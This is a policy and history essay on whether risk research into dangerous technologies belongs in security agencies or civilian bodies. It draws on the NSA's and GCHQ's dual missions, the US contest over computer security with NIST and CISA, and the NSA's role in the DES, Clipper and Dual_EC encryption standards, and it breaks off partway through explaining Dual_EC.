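# Putting technology risk work inside security agencies: the record in cybersecurity and biodefense, and what it suggests for AI

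## Why it matters which agency studies a dangerous technology

Governments study dangerous technologies in both security agencies and civilian bodies. Security agencies, which handle intelligence, defence or homeland security, work largely under secrecy rules, while civilian bodies, such as health institutes and standards laboratories, publish most of their research. In the United States and Britain, the agencies that intercept foreign communications have also done much of the work of protecting computers at home. US biodefense, meaning research, stockpiles and detection against the deliberate release of disease agents, expanded as a counter-terrorism effort after the anthrax letters of 2001. Governments now have to decide which kind of institution should study advanced AI.

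The choice matters most where the same knowledge can serve both attack and defence. Computer security offers a simple example.

### The equities problem

By January 2020 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had found a flaw in Windows 10, which ran on nearly a billion devices according to MIT Technology Review's *The NSA found a dangerous flaw in Windows*. Windows decides whether to trust a program partly by checking its digital signature, which identifies the program's maker. The flaw let an attacker forge this signature, so that malicious software would seem to come from a trusted company. O'Brien (2020) reported in *NSA discovers security flaw in Windows, Microsoft issues fix* that an attacker could also have decrypted confidential information on users' connections.

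A spy could use such a flaw to enter a foreign ministry's computers, but it also exposed American companies and government offices, some of which the NSA has a duty to protect. Twelve years earlier, the security technologist Bruce Schneier had described this conflict in *America's Dilemma* (2008). An agency that finds a flaw in a product everyone uses, he wrote, can tell the manufacturer, whose repair then protects adversaries as well as friends, or it can keep quiet and leave both exposed. The NSA called this the "equities issue". More generally, the equities problem is the conflict an agency faces when it can use the same knowledge to attack or to defend.

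In this case the NSA chose defence and told Microsoft about the flaw, after taking it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. Microsoft released a patch on 14 January 2020. The same day, the NSA published an advisory, *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020), which named the affected versions. An NSA official said the agency had shared the flaw "quickly and responsibly", but outsiders could not check this because neither Microsoft nor the NSA would say when the company had first heard of it.

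### How the NSA and GCHQ came to hold two missions

The NSA, part of the US Defense Department, has two jobs. The larger is signals intelligence, which means spying by intercepting communications or breaking into computers. The other is information assurance, which means protecting the government's own communications and computers. Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) also does both. Two other US bodies work on defence without running a signals intelligence service. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards, including those for encryption. The Department of Homeland Security helps protect civilian networks through its cyber agency, CISA. After the NSA found the Windows flaw, CISA ordered government agencies to install the patch within ten days, according to ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch*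 (2020).

The American combination of codebreaking and codemaking began in 1949, when the Pentagon was cutting its budget. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put both in a new Armed Forces Security Agency "from motives of economy and efficiency", according to Howe's internal history, *The Early History of NSA*. President Truman's memorandum of October 1952, which founded the NSA, concerned the interception of communications, and codemaking passed to the new agency on an interim basis. The National Security Council did not make communications security a national responsibility, covering civilian departments too, until 1957. The Secretary of Defense then delegated that responsibility to the NSA's director.

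Britain took a less direct route, for a time separating the protection of its communications from codebreaking. *Whitehall wiring* (Aldrich 2012) describes a 1943 inquiry at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Among some six thousand staff, the security of Allied communications was the part-time work of one man and "two or three girls". The Germans had meanwhile been reading British naval ciphers. Ten years later the government moved the protective work into a separate London Communications Security Agency. The armed services had complained of late and shoddy cipher equipment, and officials had learned that cipher machines gave off radio signals that revealed the plain text up to two hundred yards away.

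The separate agency lasted about fifteen years. It had trouble hiring good scientists because electronics firms in west London offered better pay than the government. In 1968 officials decided to merge it with GCHQ, hoping for a stronger scientific base. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* later put into law both GCHQ's power to monitor or interfere with communications and equipment and its role in advising on cryptography and the protection of information. An amendment allows it to give that advice to the general public.

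### The 2013 disclosures and the case for a split

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish classified documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The first story revealed a secret court order under which the telephone company Verizon handed over its customers' call records. These showed the numbers at both ends of each call, its time and its duration, but not what was said. The next day's stories described PRISM, a programme for collecting emails and chats from large technology companies. It targeted foreigners but also collected the messages of an unknown number of Americans. Later articles covered GCHQ and other allied services.

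Opinions of the leak differed sharply. Among its critics, David Omand, a former GCHQ director, called it the "most catastrophic loss to British intelligence ever", and the historian Sean Wilentz objected that many of the documents had nothing to do with domestic surveillance. The leak led to a reform act in June 2015, which Today in Civil Liberties History's *Secret Truman Order Creates National Security Agency* describes as the first time Congress scaled back US intelligence gathering. In 2020 a federal court ruled that the phone records programme had been illegal.

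President Obama quickly responded by appointing five outside reviewers. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), gives the clearest account of why the NSA's two missions had begun to conflict. During the Cold War, Soviet communications mostly ran on their own networks, and an American commander who learned of a weakness in American equipment could order a repair in secret. By 2013 soldiers, companies and terrorists were all using the same commercial products, and no one could secretly order the millions of private owners to repair theirs. Someone has to tell the owners about a weakness before they can fix it, which usually alerts adversaries too. Defending civilian systems therefore requires publicity, which ends the advantage an attacker gets from keeping a weakness secret.

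Clarke and colleagues concluded that the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, should become a separate agency within the Defense Department. "In an ideal world" they would have made it the core of Homeland Security's cyber work, but they expected Congress to resist moving the money. The NSA instead folded the directorate into a wider reorganisation in 2016, while its chief assured reporters that "the mission will continue" (CyberScoop, *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*).

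The NSA had declined to separate its missions before it disclosed the Windows flaw in 2020, though by then it had set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate. Priscilla Moriuchi, a former NSA official, credited the disclosure to changes the government made in 2017 to its rules on disclosing flaws. If she is right, new rules can change an agency's behaviour without moving the work elsewhere.

### Location and framing

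Choosing an agency to study a dangerous technology also means choosing the mandate, secrecy rules, staff and overseers for the work. That choice alone can greatly affect what gets published. British law, for example, requires GCHQ's director to ensure that the agency discloses information only when necessary for its functions or for criminal proceedings, so every publication needs a justification. Universities and health institutes instead presume that their work will be published.

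The other is the security framing, which means treating a problem mainly as a threat from adversaries, whichever agency does the work. US biodefense had that framing from 2001, but most of its money went to civilian health bodies. The table gives federal spending on bioweapons prevention and defense in millions of dollars, taken from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). The totals include the 2008 budget request.

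| Recipient | 2001 | 2002 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 324 | 2,980 | 27,507 |
| Defense | 734 | 1,046 | 10,189 |
| Project BioShield (purchase of drugs and vaccines) | – | – | 3,354 |
| Homeland Security, with earlier Energy programmes | 40 | 85 | 3,096 |
| All others | 229 | 859 | 4,184 |
| Total | 1,327 | 4,970 | 48,330 |

The health department's share rose ninefold in a single year. By the Federation of American Scientists' count, the department's National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, received $10.4 billion over the period, slightly more than the whole Defense Department. The security framing came with the money. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* traces how drugs and vaccines became "medical countermeasures", a category of security policy with its own institutions and budgets.

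This matters when explaining why a programme failed. If civilian scientists with security money neglected ordinary diseases, for example, the security framing would be to blame, and moving the programme to another civilian institute would not fix the problem. If a security agency used classification to hide a mistake, the more likely cause would be the programme's location inside that agency.

### What to ask of each case

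Five questions allow a comparison between cyber defence and biodefense, and later with AI:

- What did the agency publish, and how soon?
- Who outside it had the access and the skill to check the work?
- Whose rights or freedom of action did the programme limit?
- How did errors come to light: through the agency itself, an overseer, an outside researcher, a leak or an accident?
- What would a civilian home plausibly have changed?

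The phone records programme shows why the second and fourth questions need separate answers. A court that met in secret oversaw the programme, but the public learned of it from a leak.

The last question is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen. The nearest thing to a trial is Britain's separate agency of 1953, which Aldrich calls a fourth secret service. Britain had taken defensive work away from the codebreakers without opening it to outside scrutiny, so the episode provides little evidence about what a civilian body would have done. It does suggest that a small specialist agency can struggle to keep its scientists, although pay was a large part of that trouble.

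Even careful answers will support only modest conclusions. The cases come from two countries and involve a handful of agencies that copied and advised one another, so they are not independent trials. Secrecy also distorts the record, because both foiled attacks and blunders may stay classified for decades. Some defensive successes are missing too. Anne Neuberger, who ran the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate in 2020, told MIT Technology Review that the agency had long reported flaws to companies but had never before let them say so.

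Another difficulty is that many of the largest expansions followed real attacks. Clarke and colleagues recall that after September 2001, people in the executive branch and Congress believed substantial new measures were necessary. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, describe bipartisan support for health security under Presidents Bush and Obama. A civilian agency might well have grown and overreached under the same pressure.

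An agency's behavior also changes over time. According to Schneier, the NSA tended to keep flaws to itself in the 1980s, became more helpful to defenders in the 1990s, went back to hoarding flaws after 2001 and was slowly shifting again by 2008. Schneier was writing as an outsider and cites no documents for this chronology. If it is roughly correct, an agency with a dual mission is always tempted to hoard flaws, and how far it gives in depends on its leadership and on events.

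### The arguments for and against security agencies

The first argument for using a security agency is that people who break into systems learn where systems are weak. Clarke and colleagues accept that experts benefit from working on both attack and defence, but they thought the two sides could keep collaborating from separate organisations. Supporters of a combined agency can reply that Britain tried separating them and gave it up.

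Security agencies also know what attackers are doing. NSA lists warnings drawn from intelligence among its defensive functions, along with "combined defense/offence operations". GCHQ's defensive arm supplied "intelligence on the capabilities of potential attackers", according to Security Profession blog's *GCHQ, the National Technical Authority for Information Assurance* (2014). A civilian body would have to get this intelligence second-hand and often could not share it. Secrecy can also sometimes protect people. In a statement on its website quoted by Lincoln Daily News, the NSA argued that disclosing a security flaw can mean losing intelligence that "could thwart a terrorist attack", but conceded that disclosure serves the national interest in "the vast majority of cases".

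Security agencies also have secure buildings and vetted staff, which help protect findings that would be dangerous if they leaked. Their record of preventing leaks is mixed. Snowden took documents from the NSA, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers later released hacking tools stolen from the agency, which US officials believe North Korea and Russia used in destructive attacks. Security agencies can also draw on large defence budgets, which Congress protects. But the biodefense figures show that civilian bodies can also receive billions when their work is framed as security, so the funding argument is more a reason to frame the work that way than to put it inside a security agency.

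One argument against housing this work in a security agency is the conflict of interest, since staff who have found a way into a system may be reluctant to see anyone close it. Clarke and colleagues add that break-ins also do more for careers and attract more attention, because a successful one produces intelligence that senior managers can see, while steady defensive work produces little to show them. The staffing at Bletchley Park in 1943 fits this pattern well, though a country at war had other reasons to put codebreaking first.

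Trust also matters, because defenders of civilian systems depend on companies and academics who can decline to cooperate. The reviewers found that experts doubted the NSA's commitment to defence. Three years after the Snowden leaks, Curtis Dukes, the head of the agency's defensive directorate, told FCW (2016), a magazine on government technology, that companies "tend to brand us as NSA". A suspicious company may ignore good advice, so the agency's reputation can weaken defence even when its staff have done nothing wrong.

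The harm from an agency's secrecy therefore depends largely on who has to act on a finding. When one manufacturer can fix the problem, as Microsoft did, the agency can simply warn it, and secrecy does little harm. But if thousands of laboratories, companies or local governments must change what they do, or if the finding itself may be wrong, people the agency did not choose need to be able to read the work.

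AI has made this question urgent because private companies' systems can now find security weaknesses that once took government specialists to find, and Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director a role in deciding which models are dangerous. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) reported that AI companies had privately told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and that the administration had asked them to pause that work. VandeHei likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

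## The US contest between the NSA and civilian agencies over computer security

### The 1984 directive

Until the 1980s the NSA's defensive work mainly concerned classified information. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, wrote computer standards for the rest of the government. President Reagan changed this division of work in September 1984 with National Security Decision Directive 145. According to the directive, titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), computers and telephone networks were merging, and a foreign spy could learn secrets by piecing together unclassified records. Reagan therefore ordered agencies to also protect "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security.

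The NSA's director became "National Manager" for this policy, under the Secretary of Defense. The director could review and approve all security standards and equipment for government telecommunications and computers, run a centre to certify them, and review security budgets every year. The Bureau of Standards would still issue public standards, but only with the approval of a steering group under the national security adviser. The NSA could not inspect another department's facilities without permission from that department's head, and it could only advise and assist private companies.

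The NSA had worked to obtain these powers. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a document collection from the privacy group EPIC, includes a memo in which an assistant to the NSA's director wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive and removed the Bureau of Standards from the work. The assistant overstated the Bureau's removal, since it kept a subordinate role.

Civilian agencies were neglecting computer security. In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies. It found all 25 vulnerable to abuse, error or fraud, and judged staff training adequate for only two, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on three years of hearings. In 1987 GAO looked at nine agencies that were building important new systems. None had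 made security a design requirement, and eight had done no risk analysis.

NSA officials told Congress that their agency had the experience to fix this neglect. Some outsiders agreed. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption devices to military and private customers, found the NSA more methodical than the Bureau, which he called "laissez faire". Even the Bureau's deputy director, Raymond Kammer, said the NSA had technical skills that his staff were unlikely to acquire. But the directive had put the NSA in charge more than two years before GAO reported on the nine agencies, so that change had not yet ended the neglect.

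### Congress gives civilian systems to a civilian agency

Representative Jack Brooks, who had written the main law on government computing, told the committee that the "NSA has a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Representative Dan Glickman objected to Reagan's making the policy through a national security directive, which doesn't require the public notice that an ordinary regulation does. The health department's inspector general testified that he had never seen the directive. A former Treasury official who had worked on it replied that all agencies had been invited to the meetings.

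The dispute sharpened in October 1986, when Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a further directive, the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (Systems Security Steering Group, 1986). It extended the term "sensitive" to economic, agricultural, technological and other government data. Kammer told Congress that the definition covered any data worth spending money on. Mead Data Central, which ran the Nexis database of news and government information, feared that the NSA would restrict what it could sell. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions.

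Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with the House committees. It had lasted less than five months, and the witnesses mostly described harms they expected rather than ones they had suffered. Kammer said that the Bureau and the NSA had so far worked well together. The episode is still good evidence of how a mandate can affect policy, because officials with a duty to protect national security had broadened "sensitive" to cover almost everything the government knew.

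The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting sensitive unclassified information in federal computers. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems and would advise on the rest. The version that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology approved let the Bureau decide whether the NSA's technical guidelines suited civilian needs. It also created an advisory board with twelve ordinary members, eight from outside government and at least one from the NSA. The bill gave agencies no new authority to refuse freedom of information requests.

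The NSA's director, Lieutenant General William Odom, had warned that this would duplicate work the NSA was already doing, with one programme for civilian computers and another for defence. Kammer thought the two agencies would complement each other. Neither official proposed a way for the Bureau to build the expertise it lacked, though Kammer suggested the Bureau could charge other agencies for its services.

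### The 1989 memorandum

Less than two years later, Kammer was acting director of the renamed NIST. In March 1989, he and the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman, signed an agreement on how to carry out the act (The Christian Science Monitor, *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information*, 1989). That May, GAO official Socolar compared the agreement's clauses with the act for a House subcommittee, and concluded that NIST had apparently granted the NSA more than the advisory role Congress intended (*National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, 1989). The table shows the main differences between the agreement and the act.

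| Subject | Computer Security Act | 1989 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| New standards and techniques | The Commerce Secretary issues standards. The President can overrule them but cannot delegate that power, and must notify Congress. | Three NIST and three NSA staff review security techniques before publication. If a dispute lasts 60 days, either agency can take it to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, and it may go on to the President. No action follows until someone resolves it. |
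| Secure computer products | NIST draws on NSA advice where appropriate. | NIST accepts the NSA's certified ratings without further evaluation. |
| Research | NIST studies weaknesses in civilian systems and devises protections. | The NSA has a list of research duties, with no matching list for NIST. |

NIST read the review clause more narrowly, as covering proposals for new research but not finished standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay a project that NIST wanted. But the memorandum did not legally bind the Commerce Secretary, and Socolar accepted that a firm Secretary might keep control in practice. The encryption standards that NIST later developed are a better test of how the NSA used its influence.

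According to Socolar, NIST signed the agreement partly because its officials believed that the NSA had "compelling national security concerns" that justified an early look at their research. They also needed the NSA's cryptographers. Congress had transferred legal responsibility to NIST without transferring the people who knew how to do the work, so NIST went back to the NSA for help and accepted conditions.

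The formal division of responsibilities did last. NIST (1991) told federal agencies in a bulletin that the act and a new classified presidential directive had clarified who did what. The directive covered "national security" systems, a much narrower category than the sensitive information covered in 1984.

### Homeland Security and the Beckström resignation

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and the government's main cyber security post soon moved there. The department struggled to keep anyone in the post. Amit Yoran, who ran its National Cyber Security Division, left after about a year, reportedly because he felt the Bush administration was neglecting the subject, according to Scientific American's *Federal cyber security revolving door continues as Hathaway departs*. In January 2008 President Bush added a National Cyber Security Center to the department. Its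 first head was Rod Beckström, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had written a book about decentralised organisations.

Beckström resigned in March 2009, after a year. He complained in his resignation letter that the NSA "currently dominates most national cyber-efforts" (Mark 2009, *After Only 12 Months, Another U.S. Cyber-chief Resigns*). He called this "a bad strategy on multiple grounds" and wanted a credible civilian service that would work with the NSA without answering to it. He also thought that having one organisation handle all top-level government network security and monitoring threatened democracy. SC Magazine reported that there had been a proposal to move his centre to an NSA facility.

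The same letter contains evidence that the NSA's dominance may have owed as much to a lack of support for the civilian side as to any wish to take over. Beckström's centre had received only five weeks of funding in a year, and he blamed "roadblocks" inside Homeland Security and the White House budget office, neither of which the NSA controls. The letter is one official's view of a fight he had lost, but his account of the funding is more credible because it criticises his own department.

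### The proposal to split the NSA

Beckström wanted to build up a civilian rival to the NSA. Four years later, after the Snowden disclosures, reviewers appointed by President Obama proposed removing the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, from the agency. Their reasons included the conflict of interest, the low visibility of defensive work and the distrust of outsiders. They also argued that the directorate's original job, protecting military communications, was becoming a smaller part of cyber security, and that a foreign intelligence agency should not be helping to protect civilian networks.

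emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016) reprints the plan. A new Defense Information Assurance Agency would report to civilian cyber policy staff under the Secretary of Defense, outside intelligence channels. It would remain within the Pentagon, so even this reform would have left the work in a security agency. Clarke and colleagues also wanted the Senate to confirm the NSA's director, and wanted a different person to run Cyber Command, the military's force for operations on computer networks. The White House rejected the second of these ideas before it had even received the final report.

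Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, then took the agency in the opposite direction. In February 2016 he announced NSA21, a two-year reorganisation that merged the operational parts of the signals intelligence and information assurance directorates. He told an audience in Washington that the NSA had built "walls of granite" between the two, which he said "really is not the way for us to do business" (Fortune, 2016).

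He argues that spies who break into foreign networks see the tools other governments are preparing and can warn defenders at home what to look for. Defenders who find an intruder can give the spies a lead for tracing the source. Both now study much the same commercial equipment. Representative Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that the line between collecting intelligence and knowing one's own weaknesses had almost disappeared, because spies can often use a flaw that needs patching at home to break into networks abroad.

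Schiff's point supports both sides, since the overlap that makes cooperation useful also creates the conflict of interest. Clarke and colleagues had wanted the same cooperation without a shared boss. In its announcement, the NSA (2016) promised integration and left both core missions unchanged, but it gave no example of a defence that separate directorates had failed to provide, though any such examples may well be secret.

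The defensive directorate's size was also a worry, since it had about 3,000 people and signals intelligence had roughly eight times as many. Some of the directorate's supporters feared that companies would stop working with it once it was visibly part of the signals intelligence arm.

The NSA partly changed course in October 2019, when it opened a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger. Defensive work again had its own chief and a public presence, but its staff still worked closely with the intelligence side. The agency disclosed the Windows flaw three months later, though the 2017 change in disclosure rules makes it hard to say how much the new directorate contributed to that decision.

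### CISA as a civilian alternative

Congress had meanwhile strengthened the civilian side by turning Homeland Security's cyber office into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, in 2018. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* describes CISA as the government's lead civilian cyber agency, which protects federal networks, coordinates the response to attacks and helps to secure critical infrastructure. CISA is less purely civilian than NIST, because it handles some classified intelligence and belongs to a homeland security department. But it does not spy on foreign networks, so it gains nothing from leaving a security flaw unfixed.

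CISA can issue binding directives, which order civilian agencies to fix a weakness by a deadline. It publishes these directives, so companies and state governments can choose to follow them too. The directives do not apply to military or intelligence networks.

In November 2021 CISA used this power to create a public catalogue of flaws that attackers had already exploited. Civilian agencies must fix each flaw by the date in the catalogue. Software makers announce far more flaws than most organisations can fix at once, and the catalogue helps a hospital or a water company decide which to fix first. Publishing a flaw helps attackers relatively little, because some of them are already using it. The NSA could have compiled much of the same information, but a secret list would not have helped most of the people who needed it.

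CISA depends on others for some of its information. In the Windows case, it had a public channel and the legal authority to issue orders, but it would have had no order to issue if the NSA had not discovered the flaw. This is close to the arrangement Beckström had wanted, and it worked because the NSA chose to disclose the flaw.

### Dismissals and cuts

CISA also helped states protect their election systems. After the 2020 election, its first director, Chris Krebs, publicly defended the security of the vote while President Trump was claiming fraud. Trump dismissed him that November. HSToday's *DHS Joins Pentagon in Post-Election Leadership Purges* cites a Reuters report that the White House had also sought the resignation of Bryan Ware, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division. Reuters attributed this to an unnamed official.

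The quarrel resumed when Trump returned to office. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the president's thinking as saying that Trump associates CISA with Krebs's claims about the 2020 election, not with protecting dams or telephone networks. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns about the agency's ability* reports a different explanation from the White House, which accuses CISA of having been "a hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex" and says it wants the agency to return to defending federal networks and working with critical infrastructure. The accusation refers to CISA's earlier dealings with social media companies over false claims about elections. Civilian agencies can therefore face civil liberties complaints too, whatever the merits of the complaints in this case.

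CISA's staff fell 29 percent, from 3,387 just before Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to 2,389 by mid-December, according to figures that Representative Bennie Thompson gave at a hearing and CyberScoop reported. Many accounts round the loss up to a third. The acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, gave similar totals and told the hearing that CISA had "the required staff".

The administration also cut many of CISA's links with outsiders. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reported that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended an important council for working with industry in March 2025, and that many of the agency's meetings with companies stopped. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the agency lost offices that managed partnerships with states, businesses and foreign allies. These losses directly affect the agency's openness, because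 a civilian agency that relies on voluntary cooperation needs staff to work with outsiders.

In 2026 the administration proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by up to $707 million. Axios reported that this could eliminate as many as 766 full-time posts, while Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, reported 900 possible layoffs. Yet in March the new acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people, according to the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), one of the lawmakers who asked GAO in August to investigate the cuts. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 recruits were waiting for clearance by September. Andersen gave priority to operational teams and regional staff. If 300 people joined the December workforce and nobody else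 left, CISA would have about 2,700 staff, about 700 below its earlier level.

### Openness, capacity and political protection

CISA's history supports the claim that computer security work is more open in a civilian agency. CISA publishes its orders and its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities because other people have to act on them. The NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate narrowed the gap after 2019 by publishing more of its own warnings, but the NSA still decides case by case what it can safely reveal.

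The evidence on capacity is more mixed. NIST in 1989 and Beckström's centre in 2008 were both weak and had to deal with a much stronger NSA. By January 2025, however, CISA had more staff than the NSA's whole defensive directorate had in 2016. Congress can build a large civilian agency if it pays for one, but funding cannot easily give that agency the intelligence the NSA collects inside foreign networks. A civilian agency of any size will therefore need the NSA's help with some threats.

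The NSA and CISA differ most in their political protection. The NSA went through the Snowden scandal, a critical presidential review and a proposal to remove its defensive arm, and kept both missions. CISA contradicted a president about an election and later lost more than a quarter of its staff. Trump did dismiss the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, but an agency that supplies the president and the military with daily intelligence is harder to shrink than one that mainly advises others.

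CISA's civilian status only partly explains its troubles, though. The administration cut staff across much of the federal government in 2025, so CISA would probably have lost people anyway. The rest of the damage came largely from its election work, which required it to speak publicly about a result that the president disputed. That work might have hurt a security agency too, and a civilian agency without it might have fared better than CISA did.

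Political pressure can also destroy the trust that is supposed to be a civilian agency's advantage. Clark and Mannix reported in October 2026 that officials feared Trump had compromised CISA. If election offices come to doubt CISA's motives, they may ignore its sound warnings, much as companies grew wary of the NSA's defensive staff after 2013.

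## The NSA's part in public encryption standards

An encryption standard is a published method of scrambling data that companies and governments adopt so that their products work together. NIST, formerly the Bureau of Standards, has issued the main American standards since the 1970s, and much of the world uses them. NIST relied on the NSA's cryptographers even after the Computer Security Act, so the equities problem extended to the standards.

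### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the message authorising a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM's solution became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the Bureau of Standards adopted in 1977. The NSA advised IBM on the design, and outsiders soon became suspicious of its short key and unexplained lookup tables.

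A key is the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had a 128-bit key. IBM proposed a 64-bit key for DES, the NSA pressed for 48 bits, and they settled on 56. This allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 1/256 as many as 64 bits would have allowed.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, examined this decision for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He found no technical reason for the cut, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast, and NIST had no written record of how the decision was made. Steve Lipner, a Microsoft security director who also took part in the review, noted that a key shorter than Lucifer's 128 bits made DES easier to build into the chips of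 the time. That may explain the drop from 128 bits to 64, but it hardly explains the further cut to 56. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the same panel, estimated from the growth of computing power that 56 bits would have been adequate only until 1977, the year DES came into force. NIST did not withdraw support for DES until 2004.

The lookup tables, known as S-boxes, turned out to be a strength. DES scrambles each block of data in sixteen rounds, and in every round eight S-boxes each replace six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is linear arithmetic, so its security depends on the S-boxes. IBM and the NSA did not explain how they had chosen the tables' entries, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

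The explanation began to emerge when Biham and Shamir (1990) published a new kind of attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes in the key using exclusive-or (⊕), so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two messages: (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The attacker therefore knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key. If the S-box usually turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will probably change from round to round, and use the pairs that fit the prediction to work out bits of the key. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. On versions with up to fifteen rounds, their attack was faster than trying every key.

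The full sixteen rounds resisted the attack much better because the designers had known about it. Four years later, Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the S-boxes, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the IBM team understood the method by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs could produce the same output difference, so each S-box in an attacker's pattern cut the pattern's chance of success by at least three quarters. Other design rules forced every pattern to pass through many S-boxes. An attack on full DES needed about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, all encrypted on the victim's machine.

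IBM had kept its design rules secret after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. The NSA's contribution to the S-boxes themselves is less clear. Felten credits the agency with improving them, while Coppersmith credits the IBM team and mentions only "technical advice" from the NSA. Coppersmith may be biased because he was on the IBM team, but he also had firsthand knowledge of the work.

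Because of the secrecy, other designers did not know to guard against the attack. Researchers used early forms of the attack in 1988 and 1990 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Governments faced a similar trade-off in 2026, when AI systems began to find weaknesses in encryption.

### The Clipper chip

In the early 1990s AT&T was about to sell a portable device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. Before releasing it widely, the company began making a version with Clipper, a chip the NSA introduced in 1993. Clipper's 80-bit keys had nearly 17 million times as many possible values as DES keys, but the chip was designed so that the government could decrypt calls. Each device had its own master key, and two agencies, one of them NIST, each held part of it. If a court ordered a wiretap, the agencies would release their parts so that the police could decrypt the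 calls.

NIST made the scheme a federal standard in 1994 but left out the encryption algorithm, which was classified, so outside cryptographers could not examine it. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, still found a flaw in the scheme that year by experimenting with the hardware.

Each Clipper conversation began with a block of data containing the encrypted key for that conversation, which the police would need for a wiretap. The receiving chip worked only if this block passed a check, which was just 16 bits long. Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average. The user would then have the NSA's strong encryption without giving the government a usable key. The search was too slow for an ordinary phone call but practical for email or stored files. Blaze's method let users evade the government access that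 the chip was built to provide, but it did not break the encryption, so Clipper's users were no less safe from eavesdroppers.

Companies and some members of Congress opposed the scheme for broader reasons, and it had disappeared by the early 2000s. Most companies had also passed over another NSA design, NIST's digital signature standard, which could prove who had sent a message but could not keep the message secret. They chose RSA, a rival method that could do both. Lipner recalled that he and other vendors suspected the NSA of trying to slow the spread of encryption.

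In the 1990s the government was also restricting exports of strong encryption, so American companies built weaker versions for foreign customers. Many products kept these versions for compatibility after the government relaxed the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force modern connections to use the weaker encryption, in the United States as well as abroad. This left 10 to 25 percent of popular websites vulnerable, according to lecture slides from UC San Diego.

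### How the Dual_EC_DRBG back door works

The NSA designed a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Unlike buyers of a Clipper phone, who knew that the government held a key, its users had no such warning.

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. A computer gathers a little true randomness and uses a formula to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. The formula works from an internal "state", a number that must stay secret because anyone who learns it can calculate every later number in the stream. Some of the numbers are sent unencrypted over the network, for example to label a connection, and others become secret keys, so the visible numbers must not reveal the state.

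Dual_EC works with points on an elliptic curve, a set of pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy a certain equation. Two points can be added by a fixed rule to get a third, and adding *s* copies of a point *P* gives *sP*. A computer can calculate *sP* quickly, but there is no publicly known practical way for an ordinary computer to find *s* from *P* and *sP*.

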